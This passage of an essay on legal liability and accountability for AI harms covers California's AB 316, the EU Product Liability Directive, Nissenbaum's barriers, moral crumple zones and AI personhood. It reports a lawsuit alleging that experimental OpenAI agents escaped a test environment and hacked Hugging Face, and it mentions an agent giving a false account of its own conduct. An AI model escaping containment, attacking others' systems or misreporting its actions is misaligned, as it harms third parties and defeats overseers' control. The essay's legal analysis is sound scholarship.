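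1. the company owed them a duty of care,
2. it failed to take ordinary care,
3. this failure caused the harm, and the harm was of a kind the company could have foreseen, and
4. they suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The section expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also argue that other people or companies were at fault. Although neither a bank nor the supplier of its scoring model can blame the model, each can still argue that the other was at fault.

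A company also can't argue that its AI acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. For a system that learns, these are nearly the same excuse, though they require different evidence. To show that the harm was unforeseeable, a company has to discuss what it knew, what it tested and which warnings it received, and the claimant can question all of this. An argument about the AI's autonomy would have drawn attention away from the company's conduct.

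AB 316 would probably do little to help the student whose bank refused her a loan. A lender generally has no duty to lend to her, so she would have trouble with the first item on the list, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes some software companies liable without proof that they were careless. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The directive applies through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

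A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale when judging this. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so a company can't avoid it by showing that its engineers did their best.

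Proving a defect in a complicated model could still be very hard, so the directive allows a court to order the company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. But companies still have a version of the foreseeability defence. In most cases they can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

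The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses. Moffatt could not have used it to recover an air fare, and the student could not use it over her loan. Most decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR cause this kind of loss.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims sue for harm caused by someone's fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after AI agents caused harm, in some cases during testing. The product rules would be of little use in those cases, because a company that is still testing a model has usually not placed it on the market.

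### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

The best-known of these incidents is now a legal test of foreseeability. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started investigating after the attack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

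The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges harm to far more people than Hugging Face's staff and users. It accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading people about its safeguards. It also lists similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information, and argues that everyone with a connected computer must now bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition.

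The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta's argument for this is roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it knew the danger.
2. It knew that its models behave unpredictably and sometimes take destructive actions to finish a task.
3. It deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested them, in an environment with exploitable flaws.
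4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

The second step matters most for the wider question because the state treats a model's unpredictability as a reason for the company to take more care, not as a defence. On this view, OpenAI did not need to foresee an attack on Hugging Face in particular if it knew that its agents could attack somebody. The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", so it does not treat the agents as separate culprits.

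*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also objected that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because OpenAI can hardly have been surprised by a problem that every major lab knew about. A better defence would be that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of July 2026, which a trial would have to examine.

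The suit is partly an attempt to make OpenAI explain itself. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. The state wants an order to stop the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, though the court could instead count each misled customer as a violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, having to produce documents and witnesses might matter more than a small penalty.

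Members of Congress want to make such cases easier to win. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes that act's liability clause as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

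That wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not intend it and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test. If the clause requires no proof of fault, a developer could not escape liability by showing that it was careful or that nobody could have foreseen the action. But the clause concerns developers, not the banks and employers that use their models, and a loan refusal is an *intended* action of a system that a bank bought to refuse loans. The draft has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In the announcement of an earlier outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so California could presumably keep AB 316.

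### The responsibility gap

Bonta's argument about foreseeability is a legal version of a reply that philosophers have made to Andreas Matthias. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people can fairly be blamed for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for its design, and the operator becomes responsible by using it as the manual instructs. This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour depends on experiences the manufacturer did not choose and follows rules the operator can't read. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

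The reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use a machine they could not predict. A person who takes a half-trained dog to a playground can't foresee which child it will bite, but we don't think that excuses them. On this view, Matthias is wrong to focus on control over the particular action. The deployer lacks that control but fully controls whether to run the system, what powers to give it and how much to test it first.

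This seems right for reckless deployers, and if Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI was one. It is less convincing when the deployer was careful. A hospital might buy a well-tested diagnostic system that makes fewer errors than its doctors, and monitor it properly, and the system might still miss a patient's tumour. The hospital chose the risk, but the choice was a good one, and there may be nobody to blame.

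However, like Duff's blameless driver, the hospital still owes the patient an account of why it trusted the system, and the law can make it pay. Matthias identified a gap in blame, which is narrower than a gap in accountability or liability. People have long lived with this gap, because even careful surgeons and well-maintained brakes sometimes fail. Learning machines may make such blameless failures more common, and they also make it tempting to present a careless deployment as blameless.

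### Four barriers that companies helped to build

Helen Nissenbaum thought that the trouble lay less in the machines than in how people organised their work around them. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) she described four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that no one of them seems responsible for its failure.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as inevitable, like bad weather, so an error seems to need no culprit.
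- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine because it was the last thing to act before the harm occurred.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim every right over their products while their licences disclaim responsibility for what the products do.

Recent laws have weakened two of these barriers. California's AB 316 stops defendants from using the machine as a scapegoat in court, and the Product Liability Directive stops companies from excluding their liability through a licence. The barrier of bugs remains. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same challenge comes close to invoking it, because a problem shared by every lab can seem to be nobody's fault.

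The barrier of many hands is the hardest to remove. A typical agent in a shop has a developer, perhaps another company that adapted the model, a firm that wrote the instructions and a retailer that set the limits. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for American states that would treat developing the most powerful AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable for any catastrophic harm their models caused, and victims would not have to prove a defect. According to the institute's one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), every such developer in the chain would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the whole sum from one company, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

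This makes the companies, which have the contracts and the logs, work out who among them was responsible, instead of leaving that to the victim. It would help people harmed in a catastrophe, but not those with ordinary complaints. It also doesn't identify which people inside each company made the decisions that mattered. Under Robodebt, the head of a department was legally responsible for every debt, but that did not help anyone find out who had known what.

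### Who absorbs the blame

When many people contributed to a failure, the blame often goes to whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by leaving the operator to take the blame.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses, among other cases, the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had left them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, and public discussion focused more on those mistakes than on the people who had designed the division of work between pilot and autopilot.

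In a later case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the safety driver, according to investigators, was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Federal investigators criticised the company for doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver bore some of the blame, having been paid to watch the road. But Skitka's 1999 study of students had already shown how readily people stop watching when a machine is usually right, and only Uber could have designed the job to account for that.

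Critics similarly worry that the human overseers required by Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will become "liability sponges", who mainly serve to absorb blame that would otherwise reach the company. The Act itself places its duties and fines on the companies that build and use the systems. But an employer can still discipline an overseer for missing a wrong decision, and a newspaper can print the overseer's name, as happened to the doctors at Cigna.

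A fair test is to compare the blame a person receives with how much of the outcome they could have changed. The clerk who had twelve seconds for each loan refusal had far less power to change the outcome than the manager who set the quota. If the clerk alone loses a job over a wrong refusal, the clerk is serving as the bank's crumple zone. The Product Liability Directive and the SAFE AI Act's clause at least direct the claim at a company rather than at its most junior employee.

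### Whether an AI could be the defendant

Some lawyers have proposed that an AI system could be a legal person, which Air Canada seemed to suggest unintentionally. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up.

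The proposal would make AI agents legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status although they have no minds, so an AI would not need a mind either. If each agent had its own funds and insurance, a victim could claim against it directly, without working out whether the developer, the retailer or someone else was at fault. This would get around the barrier of many hands. The proposal could be most useful for an agent whose owner nobody can find, such as one that earns money online and pays for its own servers.

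The main objection to making an agent a legal person is that whoever funds it would decide how much money it has to pay claims. Suppose Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, were a legal person with the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave it. If Luna spent all the money, the landlord and staff could not collect what it owed them, and Andon Labs, which chose to put Luna in charge, would owe them nothing. The law could prevent this by requiring enough insurance, but then the insurance would protect the victims, and the law could require the owner to buy it without making Luna a person.

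AI persons would also differ from companies in how they could be held accountable. A company acts through people, and a court can question its directors, disqualify them or send them to prison. An AI person might have no human behind it whom a court could summon. Questioning the agent would be a poor substitute, since Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's lunchroom, gave a fluent but false explanation of its own behaviour. If the law required every AI person to have a human director, a human would still be the one answering to the court, as now.

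The ownerless agent remains an awkward case, but a court could seize its money without giving it rights. Maritime courts have long allowed claims against a ship itself when its owner is out of reach. The Future of Life Institute's model bill rules out personhood altogether. Under the bill, an AI model could not own property, enter into contracts or be a party to a case, and its developer could not use its autonomy, unexpected behaviour or apparent intentions as a defence. Ruling out personhood seems better for existing systems, but it would be worth reconsidering if someone built a machine that could give reliable reasons for its conduct and had something of its own to lose.

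### Paying without explaining

Suppose a law made the student's bank pay €1,000 to every applicant whom its software wrongly refused, with no need to prove fault. She would receive the money even though nobody at the bank had decided her case. The bank would also have a reason to improve the software, which is the best argument for letting machines decide and relying on liability to limit their mistakes.

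The strength of that reason depends on how many people claim. Say the bank wrongly refuses 100 people a year and could prevent half of these errors by spending €20,000 a year on better checks. If everyone claimed, the checks would save the bank €50,000 a year, so it would pay for them. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If the same share claimed against the bank, the checks would save it €2,500 a year, and it would be cheaper to keep making the errors.

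People can't claim compensation for an error they don't know about, and the student wouldn't know that the bank was wrong to refuse her unless somebody told her how it had decided. So liability can't work even as an incentive without explanations, at least for harms like hers, which are easier to hide from the victim than an injury caused by a product.

Liability without fault also tends to produce fewer explanations than liability for negligence. To win a negligence case, a claimant must show what the company did wrong, so a trial brings out the tests, the warnings and the emails. Such cases are slow and expensive, and many victims lose. If fault doesn't matter, the victim is more likely to win, but the court has less reason to ask who knew what. The company can also settle, and then there may be no public account. The Australian government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims long before an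 inquiry established what officials had known.

A contested trial can provide everything in Bovens's definition. Moffatt's small claim provided the judgement and the penalty but very little explanation. An insurance payout provides only money, and if the premium is affordable, the bank may come to treat wrong refusals as a routine expense.

It is also unclear whether a company is enough of a "someone" to answer for a decision. Bovens allows a forum to hold a whole organisation to account, and that seems adequate for most refunds and air fares. But when a company or government has to pay, the money comes from shareholders or taxpayers, while the people who chose the system may keep their jobs and bonuses. The Florida Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to consumers, is also trying to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. This lets the court judge a person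 who has far more control than a clerk or a safety driver. Holding him liable could be unfair if he did not know of the particular danger, so the state should have to prove what he knew and decided.

In 1996 Nissenbaum recommended that the law keep the duty to compensate victims separate from the duty to answer for the harm. She wanted strict liability for some kinds of software, so that victims could be compensated before anyone had traced the fault, but she did not accept payment as a substitute for finding out who was accountable. In the student's case, the bank would pay her promptly, and a director with access to the system's records would still have to tell her why she was turned down.
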